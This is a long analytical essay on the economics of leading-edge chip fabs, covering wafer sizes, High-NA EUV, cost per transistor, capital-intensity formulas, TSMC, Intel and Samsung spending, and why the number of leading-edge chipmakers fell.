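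Constructing a fab building costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, according to Exyte's figures, while the machines cost much the same in both. A $20 billion American fab with a $5 billion building would therefore cost about $2.5 billion less in Taiwan, a saving of an eighth.

### Larger wafers, and why 450 mm failed

Many machines take about as long to process a large wafer as a small one, so a larger wafer spreads the cost of each step over more chips. The move from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers had cut the cost of a chip by about 30%, and the industry planned to do the same with 450 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of 300 mm ones. New Electronics reported a 2015 target for having the technology ready. The analyst firm IC Knowledge forecast that 450 mm wafers would bring a similar saving three or four years after the first fabs using them opened.

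No production fab for 450 mm wafers opened. Equipment makers would have had to redesign almost every type of machine, at great cost, for perhaps three large buyers: Intel, Samsung and TSMC. If the plan had worked, those buyers would have needed fewer machines for the same output. The saving would also have been smallest in lithography, since a scanner that prints field by field needs about 2.25 times as many exposures to cover the bigger wafer. ASML suspended its 450 mm work in 2013 and concentrated on EUV, and there was little point in developing the other machines without a scanner.

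TSMC also had a competitive reason not to move to 450 mm wafers, according to its former research chief, Chiang Shang-yi. The move to 300 mm had helped it pull ahead of smaller foundries, but at 450 mm it would have competed only with Intel and Samsung, both then larger. Because the industry did not move to 450 mm, chipmakers have had no increase in wafer size to offset their rising costs since the early 2000s.

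### Waiting for High-NA EUV

A chipmaker can also limit the rise in costs by waiting to adopt a new machine. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the company would adopt High-NA EUV from 2030, when he expects it to be mature and cheap enough for volume production. In the Chinese transcript in 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, he also denies that adopting it later than competitors puts TSMC at a disadvantage. TSMC has already bought High-NA machines for research, according to TechNews' *台積電股東會》魏哲家* (2026).

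Machine prices explain much of the delay. If an ordinary EUV scanner can print a layer in one pass, there is no reason to use a High-NA scanner at twice the price. If the layer needs two passes, and the machines are equally fast, the choice is between two ordinary scanners for $366 million and one High-NA scanner for about $400 million. High-NA may still be cheaper overall, because it also saves a round of deposition and etching. If the layer needs three passes, High-NA is clearly cheaper, because three ordinary scanners cost $549 million. TSMC's engineers have so far kept improving their nodes without High-NA, which by this reasoning means limiting the number of layers that need extra passes.

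High-NA also exposes a smaller area at a time. This slows it down and, according to The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks*, prevents it from printing the largest AI chips in one piece. Intel offers its customers a workaround called stitching, in which the scanner prints parts of a chip separately and joins them up.

ASML and TSMC want to solve the problem by doubling the size of the mask, with a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) puts the promised productivity gain at 40%. If ASML delivers that at the same price, a $400 million scanner will cost as much per wafer as a $286 million one would today. Intel and Samsung also back the larger masks, but only TSMC has given a schedule, according to Chen's *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks* (2026).

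Intel moved much earlier, installing the first commercial High-NA scanner in Oregon in 2024. ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (July 2026) that Intel was shipping some processors with layers printed on the new machines. The yields matched those from ordinary EUV.

Intel can print those layers on either kind of scanner, though, so its current node does not depend on High-NA. The announcement is good evidence that the machine works in a real factory, but weak evidence that it saves money. By September, Intel had run more than a million wafers through High-NA machines, including those used for machine tests and research, according to ASML (2026). Intel has its own reasons for adopting High-NA early, since it was slow to move to first-generation EUV and its 10 nm node ran years late.

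High-NA adoption elsewhere is only beginning. Samsung plans to use it for future DRAM, according to ASML (2026), and ASML booked revenue from just two High-NA systems in the last quarter of 2025.

### Are transistors still getting cheaper?

A chipmaker can accept a more expensive wafer if it holds enough extra transistors. If wafer cost rises by a factor of w from one node to the next and the number of transistors per wafer rises by a factor of d, the cost per transistor changes by a factor of w/d.

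New Electronics reports that w was about 1.12 for a wafer of a given size in the 1980s and 1990s. With d close to 2, the cost per transistor fell by about 44% each generation. In the 2000s, w rose to 1.20 and the decline slowed to 40%. Then double patterning became standard. The consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS) projected that a wafer would cost 70% more at 20 nm than at 28 nm, and 60% more at 14 nm than at 20 nm. Even if density doubled both times, the cost per transistor would fall by only 15% and then 20%. But foundries kept much of their 20 nm wiring at the next node, so density rose by far less than double.

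Milind Shah of Google, which buys chips, argued in 2023 that the cost of a transistor had been roughly flat since 28 nm, a node from the early 2010s. But Bits&Chips reports that ASML, at its 2024 investor day, set out plans to keep increasing the number of good transistors printed per euro well into the next decade. ASML sells the machines that do the printing, and its forecast covers only printing, which is one part of a transistor's cost.

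Some of the disagreement probably comes from mixing up price and cost. Customers see the price of a wafer, which includes the foundry's profit. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so it sold its products for about three times what they cost to make. In 2019 the margin was 46%, and it sold them for less than twice their cost. That increase in margin would raise the price of a wafer by about 60% even if its cost stayed the same. Transistors could therefore stop getting cheaper for Google even as TSMC's cost of making them kept falling.

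The depreciation estimates in the previous section, which exclude profit, rise by 20% from 5 nm to 3 nm and by 33% from 3 nm to 2 nm. TSMC has put the density gain for a typical chip at about 30% for the first step and 15% for the second. On these figures, the capital cost per transistor fell by 8% and then rose by 16%. For logic circuits alone, density rose by about 60% in the first step, and the capital cost per transistor fell by about a quarter. But processors also contain a lot of SRAM, a fast kind of memory whose cells have almost stopped shrinking.

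This calculation is too rough to show whether transistors are now getting slightly cheaper or slightly more expensive, because the 2 nm figure is a projection from 2022 and depreciation is only part of the cost of a wafer. But the result is far from the old pattern, in which the capital cost per transistor halved every four years. Customers still move to new nodes because the chips are faster and use less power, and for a company that runs data centres, those gains can be worth more than cheaper transistors. A new fab now depends much more on customers who value those gains than it did when every buyer could expect a lower price per transistor.

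### Research and design

A new node also has large fixed costs beyond the price of the fab, including the research needed to develop the process. TSMC's operating expenses, which are mostly research, were about $3.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 7.8% of revenue. A rival with a tenth of TSMC's sales would have to spend 78% of its revenue to spend the same amount.

The foundry's customers pay to design the chips. New Electronics cited a 2010 industry study that forecast the hardware design of a complex chip would cost more than $40 million within three years. The analyst Gary Smith thought most companies would give up at around $60 million. IBS later estimated the cost of a 5 nm design at about $540 million, including software. That is $5.40 per chip when spread over 100 million phone chips, but $540 per chip when spread over one million. Products that sell in small numbers therefore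 tend to stay on older nodes, which leaves the owner of a leading-edge fab with fewer customers to fill it.

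## How much a chipmaker can afford to spend

A leading-edge chipmaker can spend between a third and a half of its revenue on buildings and machines every year and stay in business. The amount it can afford therefore rises and falls with its chip sales. If it spends 35% of revenue, it needs sales of about $19 billion a year to pay for a single $20 billion fab over three years, and in practice it needs a good deal more. TSMC's annual sales passed $19 billion long ago. Its capital spending is about ten times what it was in 2010 but is no larger as a share of revenue.

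### The revenue needed for one fab

Capital intensity is a firm's capital expenditure divided by its revenue in the same year. A firm with revenue of R a year and a capital intensity of k spends k × R × T on buildings and machines over T years. If a fab costs C and takes T years to build, the firm can pay for it out of its own sales only if k × R × T is at least C. The smallest revenue that will do is

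R = C ÷ (k × T)

With a fab at $20 billion, a capital intensity of 35% and three years of construction, R is $20 billion ÷ 1.05, or about $19 billion a year. The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Cost of the fab | Capital intensity | Years | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 35% | 3 | $19 billion |
| $20 billion | 50% | 3 | $13 billion |
| $20 billion | 20% | 3 | $33 billion |
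| $20 billion | 35% | 5 | $11 billion |
| $32 billion | 35% | 3 | $30 billion |

The 20% row uses the average for the whole chip industry in 2019, and the $32 billion row uses Hunt's projection for a 2 nm plant.

For a company that wants to stay at the leading edge, T is the time between nodes, which is about three years. TSMC began volume production at 2 nm in late 2025 and plans to start its next full node, A14, in 2028. The five-year row therefore makes a fab look more affordable than it is, because a firm that needed five years to save for each fab would fall further behind with every node.

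The formula also assumes that revenue stays the same. TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) projects revenue growth of about 25% a year from 2024 to 2029. At that rate, three years of sales add up to 3.8 times the first year's, and a firm could start a $20 billion fab with first-year revenue of $15 billion. It would need $21 billion in first-year revenue if its sales were shrinking by 10% a year. The firm has to commit before it knows its future sales, so the limit depends on the revenue it expects.

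### What the formula leaves out

The $19 billion is a floor because a chipmaker has other large bills to pay from the same revenue.

One is research. TSMC spent $30 billion on it in the five years to 2025, alongside $167 billion of capital expenditure. That is $6 billion a year, and a smaller firm developing the same node could not spend much less. ICLE reports that capital expenditure and research together often exceed 40% to 60% of TSMC's revenue. If D is the yearly research bill and m is the share of revenue that a firm can put into both, the formula becomes

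R = (C ÷ T + D) ÷ m

With D at $6 billion and m at 50%, the revenue needed for one $20 billion fab rises to $25 billion.

A chipmaker also has to spend some of its capital budget on things other than the new fab. In 2026 TSMC is putting 70% to 80% of its capital budget into advanced nodes, about 10% into specialty chips, and the rest into packaging, testing and making masks. If only three quarters of a firm's capital budget is available for the new fab, the threshold rises again, to about $30 billion.

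A firm rarely needs just one fab. On the same assumptions, building two at $32 billion each would require revenue of about $69 billion. The revenue required keeps rising, because TSMC warned in January 2026 that the same capacity costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm and will cost even more at A14.

Spending on different nodes also overlaps. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives five to seven years as the time to develop a node like A14, build the capacity and reach full production. Because a new node arrives every three years, a chipmaker pays for research on one node while it builds factories for another. Outside funding can help, but lenders and partners also want to know where the sales will come from.

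### What a half-empty fab does to its owner

All these calculations assume that the firm's existing fabs are full. Under the same write-off rules as before, a 2 nm fab that costs $32 billion and can start 35,000 wafers a month depreciates by about $5 billion a year. Suppose, hypothetically, that a finished wafer sells for $25,000 and requires $7,000 of labour, power and materials.

| Per year | Full fab | Half-empty fab |
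|---|---|---|
| Wafers sold | 420,000 | 210,000 |
| Revenue | $10.5 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Labour, power and materials | $2.9 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cash left over | $7.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Depreciation | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Profit or loss | $2.6 billion profit | $1.2 billion loss |
| Years to earn back $32 billion | 4.2 | 8.5 |

The half-empty fab loses money only because of depreciation. It still brings in $3.8 billion of cash a year, so its owner would be foolish to close it. But the owner will need eight and a half years to recover the investment, and by then the leading edge will be two or three nodes ahead.

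The owner might also cut prices. At $17,000 a wafer, a full fab would lose about $0.8 billion a year, less than a half-empty one would lose at $25,000. Any price above $7,000 brings in some cash. Other chipmakers then have to match the lower price or lose orders, so one firm's surplus capacity can cause a slump across the industry.

An underused fab also leaves less money for the next one. At a capital intensity of 35%, a full fab in this example contributes $11 billion over three years towards its successor. It takes about three full fabs, or six half-empty ones, to pay for a new one. This is a large part of why scale matters so much in chipmaking. A company with a single leading-edge fab can make a profit every year and still be unable to pay for the next node.

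Even a successful fab runs below capacity while production builds up. TSMC expected the start of 2 nm production to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026. On about $100 billion of revenue for those six months, that is $3 billion to $4 billion less gross profit.

To avoid idle plants, TSMC can shift some production between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines, and it has been converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips. It also checks customers' forecasts. C. C. Wei, its chief executive, told analysts in July 2026 that he believes each customer's forecast, but "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Presumably several customers are planning to win the same sales. TSMC therefore looks at the data centres where its chips will end up, including the buildings and the racks. By October it had sent its own teams to check construction and power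 supplies at American sites, according to 张.

### TSMC's spending since 2009

TSMC's capital spending has mostly stayed between 30% and 50% of its revenue since 2009, with a peak above 50% in 2021, according to ICLE. It was about 33% of revenue in 2024, at $29.8 billion, and 34% in 2025, at $40.9 billion out of $122 billion.

TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about half of its 2025 revenue of $122 billion. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports the company's October forecast of 44% revenue growth. That growth would bring 2026 revenue to about $176 billion. Capital spending would then be 34% to 36% of revenue, close to the share in the two previous years.

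TSMC changed its plans during the year, and the changes are informative:

| Forecast made in | Revenue growth in 2026 | Implied revenue | Planned capital expenditure | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Close to 30% | $159 billion | $52–56 billion | 33–35% |
| July | Slightly above 40% | $171 billion | $60–64 billion | 35–37% |
| October | About 44% | $176 billion | $60–64 billion | 34–36% |

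Between January and October, TSMC added $8 billion to its budget, the price of a large fab in 2010, but the budget's share of revenue barely changed. If TSMC had kept its budget fixed, stronger sales would have lowered that share.

The simple formula is better at showing which firms are too small to build a fab than at predicting how many a very large firm will build. With revenue of $176 billion and a capital intensity of 35%, TSMC can spend about $185 billion in three years. Three quarters of that would buy seven fabs at $20 billion each, or four at $32 billion. Yet Wei said in October that nearly 20 plants were under construction. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 20 include packaging plants, which cost less than leading-edge fabs, and because TSMC will spread the work over several years in which it expects sales to keep growing.

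TSMC could also finance far more than it spends. In the third quarter of 2026, its operations brought in NT$920 billion of cash, and it spent less than half of that, NT$443 billion, on capital expenditure. Its cash and securities had grown from $98 billion at the end of 2025 to $126 billion, enough to build six $20 billion fabs. At the time, customers were asking for more capacity than TSMC had.

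Fear of overbuilding explains some of this restraint. In January an analyst asked Wei whether the demand for AI chips was real. Wei replied that he was "very nervous about it" too, and that investing more than $50 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster". Physical limits also slow expansion, since a fab takes years to build and needs machines that only a few companies make. TSMC probably would not have built much more even with more money.

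### Intel and Samsung

Intel and Samsung spend a larger share of their chip revenue on capital projects than TSMC does, but have achieved less at the leading edge. In 2024 Intel spent about $24 billion, or 45% of its $53 billion revenue. Samsung's chip division spent about 46 trillion won, or 42% of its 111 trillion won revenue. TSMC spent more than Intel that year, but that was only 33% of its revenue.

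The gap between Intel and TSMC widens when research is included. ICLE puts Intel's 2024 research spending at $16.5 billion, or 31% of revenue, and TSMC's at $6.4 billion, or about 7%. The figures aren't directly comparable because Intel also designs chips, which TSMC leaves to its customers. But Intel still has to pay for that design work, and its capital expenditure and research together came to about 76% of revenue, before manufacturing wages and materials.

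Intel was spending too much on research and capital projects. If it had kept the two to half of its revenue, it would have had $10 billion a year left for capital projects after research, enough for one $20 billion fab every two years. Its capital spending was more than twice that, partly funded by governments and investment partners. It made a heavy loss in 2024 and cut its capital spending in 2025.

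Samsung's figure is harder to interpret because most of its chip revenue comes from memory. That revenue rises and falls with memory prices, so Samsung's capital intensity can change even when its building plans stay the same. Memory has been extremely profitable in 2026. In July, Wei said he was jealous of the money his South Korean competitor was making and of a memory company's 86% gross margin. Samsung can use its memory profits to build foundry capacity that its foundry customers alone could not pay for.

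Wei doubts that this will be enough for Samsung, or that government support will be enough for Intel. He argued that customers can't switch foundries quickly because they have to learn the new technology, make test chips and prepare for production, which takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in saying so. But if he is even roughly right, a challenger has to pay for a fab and then wait years for the revenue meant to justify it. Its capital intensity will look alarming during that time even if its plan is good.

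### Moore's limit at 1% of world output

Gordon Moore's argument in 1995 was about the whole industry. If chip sales are a share s of world output Y, and chipmakers spend a share k of their sales on fabs, then the number of fabs they can build in a year is

k × s × Y ÷ C

Chipmakers can keep up with a rising C as long as s rises quickly. For s to follow Moore's trend line, which reached 1% by about 2005, chip sales had to grow about 13% a year faster than the world economy. Once s levels off, sales grow only as fast as world output, perhaps 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. If the cost of a fab grows by 19% a year, as Rock's law predicts, the number of new fabs the industry can afford then halves every five or six years. This kind of squeeze is why Moore expected money to determine the pace of progress.

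Chip sales levelled off as a share of world output much sooner than Moore expected. In 2005 they were about $227 billion, or just under half a percent, hardly a larger share than in 1995. By his reasoning, rising factory costs should therefore have squeezed chipmakers more than he feared.

Since 1995, fab costs have grown by 8% to 10% a year, about half the rate under Rock's law. With sales growing at 5% a year, the number of fabs the industry can afford halves only every 15 to 25 years. Fabs have also become much bigger, so the industry needs fewer of them for the same output.

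Chip sales may now be reaching Moore's 1% of world output, about twenty years late. World output is around $120 trillion, so 1% is $1.2 trillion. TSMC estimates that sales of chips other than memory were $611 billion in 2025. In 2026 they would reach about $700 billion if they grew by the 14% that TSMC forecast in January for the foundry industry, or $880 billion if they grew as fast as TSMC's own revenue. Memory sales would have to make up the remaining $320 billion to $500 billion. That would have been implausible a few years ago, but it could happen at current memory prices.

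There is no obvious reason to expect a hard stop at 1% of world output. Sales of crude oil already exceed 2%, at about $2.6 trillion a year (100 million barrels a day at $70 a barrel). Moore was probably right that no industry can outgrow the world economy forever, but 1% was only a guess at the limit.

### The economic limit that Rupp and Selberherr expected

Fifteen years after Moore's talk, *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law* (Rupp and Selberherr, 2010) also argued that economics would limit progress. Since then, chipmakers' finances have fared better than Moore's law.

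In 2010 TSMC had revenue of about $13 billion and spent about $6 billion, or some 45% of revenue, on capital projects. Three years of spending at that level would have bought two fabs at the $8.5 billion that Toshiba paid for its flash memory plant. Three years at the 2026 level would buy nine fabs at $20 billion each, or almost six at $32 billion. Although fabs became two to four times as expensive, TSMC can afford roughly three to four times as many.

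But the technology is now improving more slowly. TSMC expects its A14 process to fit close to 20% more transistors into a given area than its 2 nm process, after about three years of work. Doubling every two years would have given 180% more. Physics accounts for some of the slowdown, but it is hard to say how much, because a chipmaker can often get around a physical obstacle by paying for more processing steps. To the extent that it can, the limit is economic, and it has shown up as smaller gains for the money and fewer firms able to pay.

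### A limit that moves with demand

The American chip industry as a whole has also kept its investment close to a constant share of sales. According to ICLE, its capital expenditure and research rose from about $28 billion in 2001 to $119.5 billion in 2024, and stayed at around 30% of revenue throughout. (This average includes fabless companies, which spend heavily on research and little on factories, so it is weaker evidence about fabs than TSMC's own record.)

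Spending on leading-edge fabs has therefore been limited to a share of revenue, and that limit has risen with demand. No particular sum, whether $1 billion or $20 billion, has proved more than the largest chipmakers would pay. When an analyst asked TSMC for a three-year spending plan in July 2026, its finance chief, Wendell Huang, declined to give a number but said the company "will not hesitate to invest" as long as there were business opportunities.

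A ceiling like this can also fall if revenue drops. 张 reports that analysts expect TSMC to spend $75 billion on average in 2027, with UBS forecasting $90 billion. If revenue grows by another 25%, to $220 billion, spending would be 34% to 41% of sales, which is normal for TSMC. If revenue falls by 20%, to $141 billion, spending would be 53% to 64% of sales, above the 2021 peak.

TSMC could respond by cutting its budget, as it did when its spending fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to $30 billion in 2023, but it would still face depreciation on what it had already built. Under the write-off rules used above, the buildings and machines it is paying for in 2026 will alone add almost $10 billion a year to its costs for five years. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, supplied 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so its ability to cover those costs depends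 largely on how long demand for AI lasts.

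## How rising costs reduced the number of leading-edge chipmakers

About 25 companies made leading-edge chips in 2002, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do now. Rising costs explain much of the decline, because the revenue a company needed to stay at the leading edge grew faster than its market. But Intel lost its lead through technical mistakes rather than lack of money, and costs alone don't explain why TSMC has stayed so far ahead.

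### The number of chipmakers at each node

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) reports that 25 companies had a leading-edge fab in 2002–03, when 130 nm was the newest node, and that four did in 2014–16.

The table below extends their count to 2 nm. From 7 nm onwards, a company counts if it had the node in volume production before anyone started the next one. Companies name their nodes differently, so a rough equivalent under another name also counts. Intel's 10 nm, for example, packs transistors about as tightly as TSMC's 7 nm. *Standard Node Trend* (Jones, 2017) converts every company's nodes to a common scale for this reason. The figures from 90 nm to 22 nm are estimates that assume the same share of companies, about a quarter, dropped out at every node.

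| Node | First volume production | Chipmakers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 2001 | 25 | Thompson and Spanuth |
| 90 nm | 2003 | About 18 | Estimate |
| 65 nm | 2005 | About 14 | Estimate |
| 45 nm | 2007 | About 10 | Estimate |
| 32/28 nm | 2009 | About 7 | Estimate |
| 22/20 nm | 2011 | About 5 | Estimate |
| 16/14 nm | 2014 | 4 | Thompson and Spanuth: Intel, TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries |
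| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel (as 10 nm) |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 2 | TSMC, Samsung |
| 3 nm | 2022 | 2 or 3 | TSMC, Samsung, and arguably Intel |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 3 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel (as 18A) |

Other counts can be lower because their criteria are narrower. EMSNow's *Wafer Capacity by Feature Size Shows Rapid Growth at &lt;10nm* lists only Samsung and TSMC below 10 nm in 2019 because it classifies nodes by name, and Intel's was called 10 nm. SemiMedia reports that TSMC was the only "pure-play" foundry at 7 nm and 5 nm in 2020, a category that excludes Samsung because it also sells its own chips.

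The number of leading-edge chipmakers stopped falling around 2020, but the three remaining companies differ greatly in how much they make for other firms. TSMC had 58% of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2023 and Samsung had 12%, according to *Reshoring and Restoring* (Achilles, Peinert and Rangel, 2024). TSMC also makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Samsung has the technology but has struggled to find customers. ICLE reports that in July 2025 Samsung was about to delay its Texas fab for lack of orders, but a large order from Tesla then rescued the project. Intel has been making 18A chips since late 2025, mostly for itself.

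Two other companies are trying to reach the leading edge. Rapidus, a Japanese firm founded in 2022, has made trial 2 nm transistors and has been aiming for volume production in 2027. SMIC, China's largest foundry, can't buy EUV scanners because of export controls, so it makes 7 nm chips by patterning the same layer several times. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) put SMIC about five years behind TSMC. It also quotes Hutcheson as saying that ten years earlier Chinese chipmakers had been two generations behind, and that five years later they still were.

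### Why there was room for fewer firms

If a segment has yearly revenue of S, and each firm in it needs revenue of at least R to keep up, then the number of firms N can be no more than

N = S ÷ R

The number falls whenever R grows faster than S, even if the market is growing quickly. Suppose S is $60 billion and R is $10 billion, so there is room for six firms. If R grows by 19% a year, as fab costs do under Rock's law, and S grows by 8%, the number of firms shrinks by about 9% a year and halves in

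ln 2 ÷ ln(1.19 ÷ 1.08) ≈ 7 years

By then the segment is worth about $104 billion, but each firm needs $34 billion, and only three fit.

Thompson and Spanuth estimate that a leading-edge chipmaker's fixed costs, including process development, rose by 13% a year while the chip market grew by 5%. At those rates, the number of firms would halve about every nine years, falling from 25 in 2002 to about nine in 2016. It actually fell to four, so rising costs explain a little over half of the decline in proportional terms. This result is sensitive to the growth rates. If fixed costs had risen by only 10% a year, the number of firms would have taken 15 years to halve.

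The formula also gives too many firms when applied to a single year. Thompson and Spanuth suggest that leading-edge chips brought in up to 30% of the industry's $343 billion revenue in 2016, or about $100 billion, and that a new fab cost roughly $7 billion. A firm that spends 35% of its revenue on capital projects needs annual revenue of about $6.7 billion to pay for one such fab over three years. The $100 billion would therefore support 15 firms, nearly four times as many as there were.

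Part of the gap exists because the fabless companies that designed many of these chips kept much of the $100 billion, and chipmakers had to pay for research as well as fabs. Intel also took far more than an equal share. Its revenue was $59 billion in 2016, which left its rivals a much smaller market than the total suggests. S ÷ R is an upper limit, and it is more useful for predicting whether the number of firms will rise or fall than for predicting the number itself.

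On average, consolidation more than made up for rising costs for the surviving firms. If the remaining firms had always split the market equally, each one's share would have grown from 4% to 25%, or about 14% a year. Since the market also grew 5% a year, each firm's revenue would have grown much faster than costs, which rose 13% a year. Intel benefited much less because it already had a dominant share when the others left. According to Thompson and Spanuth, its fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to more than 100% in a decade.

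Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, if these trends continued, there would be room for only one leading-edge chipmaker by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They meant this as proof that the trends couldn't continue, and expected chipmakers to slow down instead. They also thought demand would weaken as customers moved from general-purpose processors to specialised chips. When general-purpose processors were improving by 48% a year, a company had to make about 83,000 specialised chips, each 100 times faster at one task, to justify the cost. Once improvement slowed to 8% a year, 15,000 were enough.

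Customers did move to specialised chips, but this helped the leading chipmakers. The most valuable specialised chips are for AI, and TSMC makes them in the same fabs as its other advanced products. S has therefore been growing faster than R. If TSMC's revenue grows by 25% a year, as it projects, and the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by 10%, the number of firms that revenue could support doubles every five or six years. By the fuller estimate in the previous section, a firm needs about $30 billion a year to keep building one $20 billion fab after another. TSMC's expected revenue for 2026 would support nearly six such firms.

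### Why a bigger market may not have more firms

The economist John Sutton explained in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) why all that revenue may not bring in more competitors. A sunk cost is *exogenous* if every entrant has to pay it whatever its rivals do, like the price of the smallest workable fab. It is *endogenous* if firms choose how much to spend to make a better product. A better product wins more revenue in a bigger market, so every firm spends more on quality. The extra sales then fund higher spending by the same few firms rather than supporting new ones.

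A simple model shows the difference. Suppose N identical firms share a market with revenue S. More firms mean lower prices, so each firm's profit before fixed costs is S/N². If it costs a fixed amount F to enter, firms keep entering until S/N² = F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

A market four times as large therefore holds twice as many firms.

Now let each firm choose its quality, u, at a cost of F = u^β. A 1% increase in quality then costs about β% more. Firms keep improving their product until a further improvement would cost as much as it brings in, which in this model means βF = 2S(N − 1)²/N³. They also keep entering until profit only just covers the cost, so F = S/N² as before. Dividing one equation by the other gives

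β = 2(N − 1)²/N

The market size, S, no longer appears in the equation, so it doesn't affect the number of firms. If β is 2, N is about 2.6, so there is room for two firms whether the market is worth $10 billion or $1 trillion. If β is 4, there is room for three.

Nobody knows β for chipmaking, but TSMC's behaviour fits the theory fairly well. Its capital spending has roughly kept pace with its revenue since 2010, so R is partly a choice made by the largest firm, and it rises when that firm does well. The fit isn't perfect, because much of TSMC's spending buys extra capacity rather than better technology, and a smaller rival doesn't need to match that capacity. But the rival does need a node that is nearly as good, and TSMC's research budget also grows with its sales.

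### How the exits happened

AMD, Intel's main competitor in processors, gave up its fabs in 2009 by moving them into GlobalFoundries, a new company it formed with an investment firm owned by the Abu Dhabi government. The investors paid $2.1 billion, of which $700 million went to AMD, and GlobalFoundries took on about $1.2 billion of AMD's debt. ICLE says AMD recognised how hard it would be to keep paying the rising cost of manufacturing, while Achilles and colleagues say a lack of funding forced it out of manufacturing.

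High fab costs were only part of AMD's problem. Its 2008 revenue was nearly $6 billion, above the $3.3 billion that the simple formula requires for a $3.5 billion fab. But AMD was making heavy losses and had spent $4.3 billion in cash on the graphics chipmaker ATI in 2006. A richer company of the same size might have kept its fabs for another node or two.

In 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion over three years to take over IBM's loss-making chip factories. IBM paid the buyer because the factories came with commitments that would cost more than the equipment was worth. IBM wanted to keep designing chips and doing research without paying for fabs, and in return GlobalFoundries promised to supply it with chips for ten years, down to 10 nm.

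Of the main exits, GlobalFoundries' fits the S ÷ R mechanism best. The company abandoned its 7 nm node in August 2018 after deciding that the likely returns didn't justify the risk. Its former head had estimated that a 7 nm fab would cost $10 billion to $12 billion. If GlobalFoundries spent 35% of its revenue on capital investment, it would have needed about $10 billion to $11 billion in yearly revenue to pay for one in three years. It had about $6 billion. AMD, its founding customer, announced the same week that TSMC would make all of its 7 nm processors and graphics chips.

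UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, also stopped at 14 nm. It had already lost the chip designer Xilinx to Samsung and TSMC at 28 nm. Since then UMC has made steady profits on older nodes, and in 2024 it agreed to develop a 12 nm process with Intel. In 2025 the trade press reported that UMC was considering a 6 nm project with Intel.

Foundries that stopped at older nodes survived but earned less for each wafer. Between 2014 and 2019, revenue per wafer fell by 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at SMIC, while it rose by 13% at TSMC, according to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*. A foundry that leaves the leading edge therefore finds it harder to return, because the next fab costs more and the foundry earns less per wafer to pay for it.

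### Memory chips

Memory chipmakers consolidated similarly. Seven of the nine American makers of DRAM had left the business by 1986, after Japanese rivals offered better chips at lower prices. Later price slumps ruined other companies. Qimonda of Germany became insolvent in 2009 and Elpida of Japan in 2012, and Micron of the United States bought Elpida for about $2.5 billion. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now dominate the market, although smaller Chinese firms are trying to catch up.

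The memory chip market is fairly good evidence that high costs reduce the number of firms. It also shrank to a handful of firms, without the fabless companies and exclusive deals that Achilles and colleagues blame for concentration in processors. They use memory as evidence against the cost explanation. They argue that weak competition in processors must have another cause, because a leading-edge memory fab needs about as much capital as one for processors, yet the memory market is intensely competitive.

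Achilles and colleagues make a stronger case about how the remaining firms compete. Memory chips are standard products, so a computer maker can switch from Samsung to Micron without redesigning anything. That probably explains why three memory makers of comparable size can coexist, while TSMC is far ahead of Samsung and Intel in logic chips. SK Hynix even overtook Samsung in memory in 2025.

Three firms were enough to keep competition in memory fierce during a glut, but not during a shortage. In 2023, Micron and its rivals were in the worst slump since 2001. In 2026, AI data centres have caused a severe shortage, and memory makers' profits have soared. The same three companies also make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They can't add fabs quickly, and buyers have almost no other suppliers.

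### Why money was not enough

Intel had plenty of money when it lost its lead. According to Thompson and Spanuth, it spent $183 billion on research and new fabs in about a decade. It reached 14 nm before TSMC had an equivalent, but its 10 nm node was several years late because too many chips came out faulty.

Intel had used repeated patterning instead of EUV. Some features needed as many as six exposures, and each extra exposure could introduce a defect. At the same time, Intel switched some of the wiring to cobalt and moved the electrical contacts to the top of the transistors' gates. ICLE mostly blames Intel's decision to avoid EUV, though it considers the decision reasonable given what Intel knew.

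Avoiding EUV can't be the whole explanation, because TSMC's first 7 nm process, which entered volume production in 2018, didn't use it either. Intel was attempting a bigger increase in density and introducing more new techniques at once. TSMC was more cautious and added EUV to a few layers in a second version of 7 nm a year later.

Failed projects in China show even more clearly that money alone isn't enough to build a working fab. According to ICLE, around a dozen high-profile projects collapsed after spending an estimated $50 billion to $100 billion without earning any revenue. That was enough to pay for several leading-edge fabs, but the companies lacked the necessary expertise and suppliers.

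Rising costs therefore explain why so few companies competed at 10 nm and below better than they explain why TSMC won. They also make mistakes much harder to recover from, because a chipmaker that is late with one node loses customers whose purchases would have helped pay for the next. Intel's technical failure eventually led to financial failure.

### Intel's warning about 14A

In July 2025, Intel said it might drop 14A, the node after 18A, and all later nodes unless it won a major outside customer. That would have left TSMC and Samsung as the only leading-edge chipmakers. Intel had already cancelled its 20A node and had stopped promoting 18A to other companies because too few were interested.

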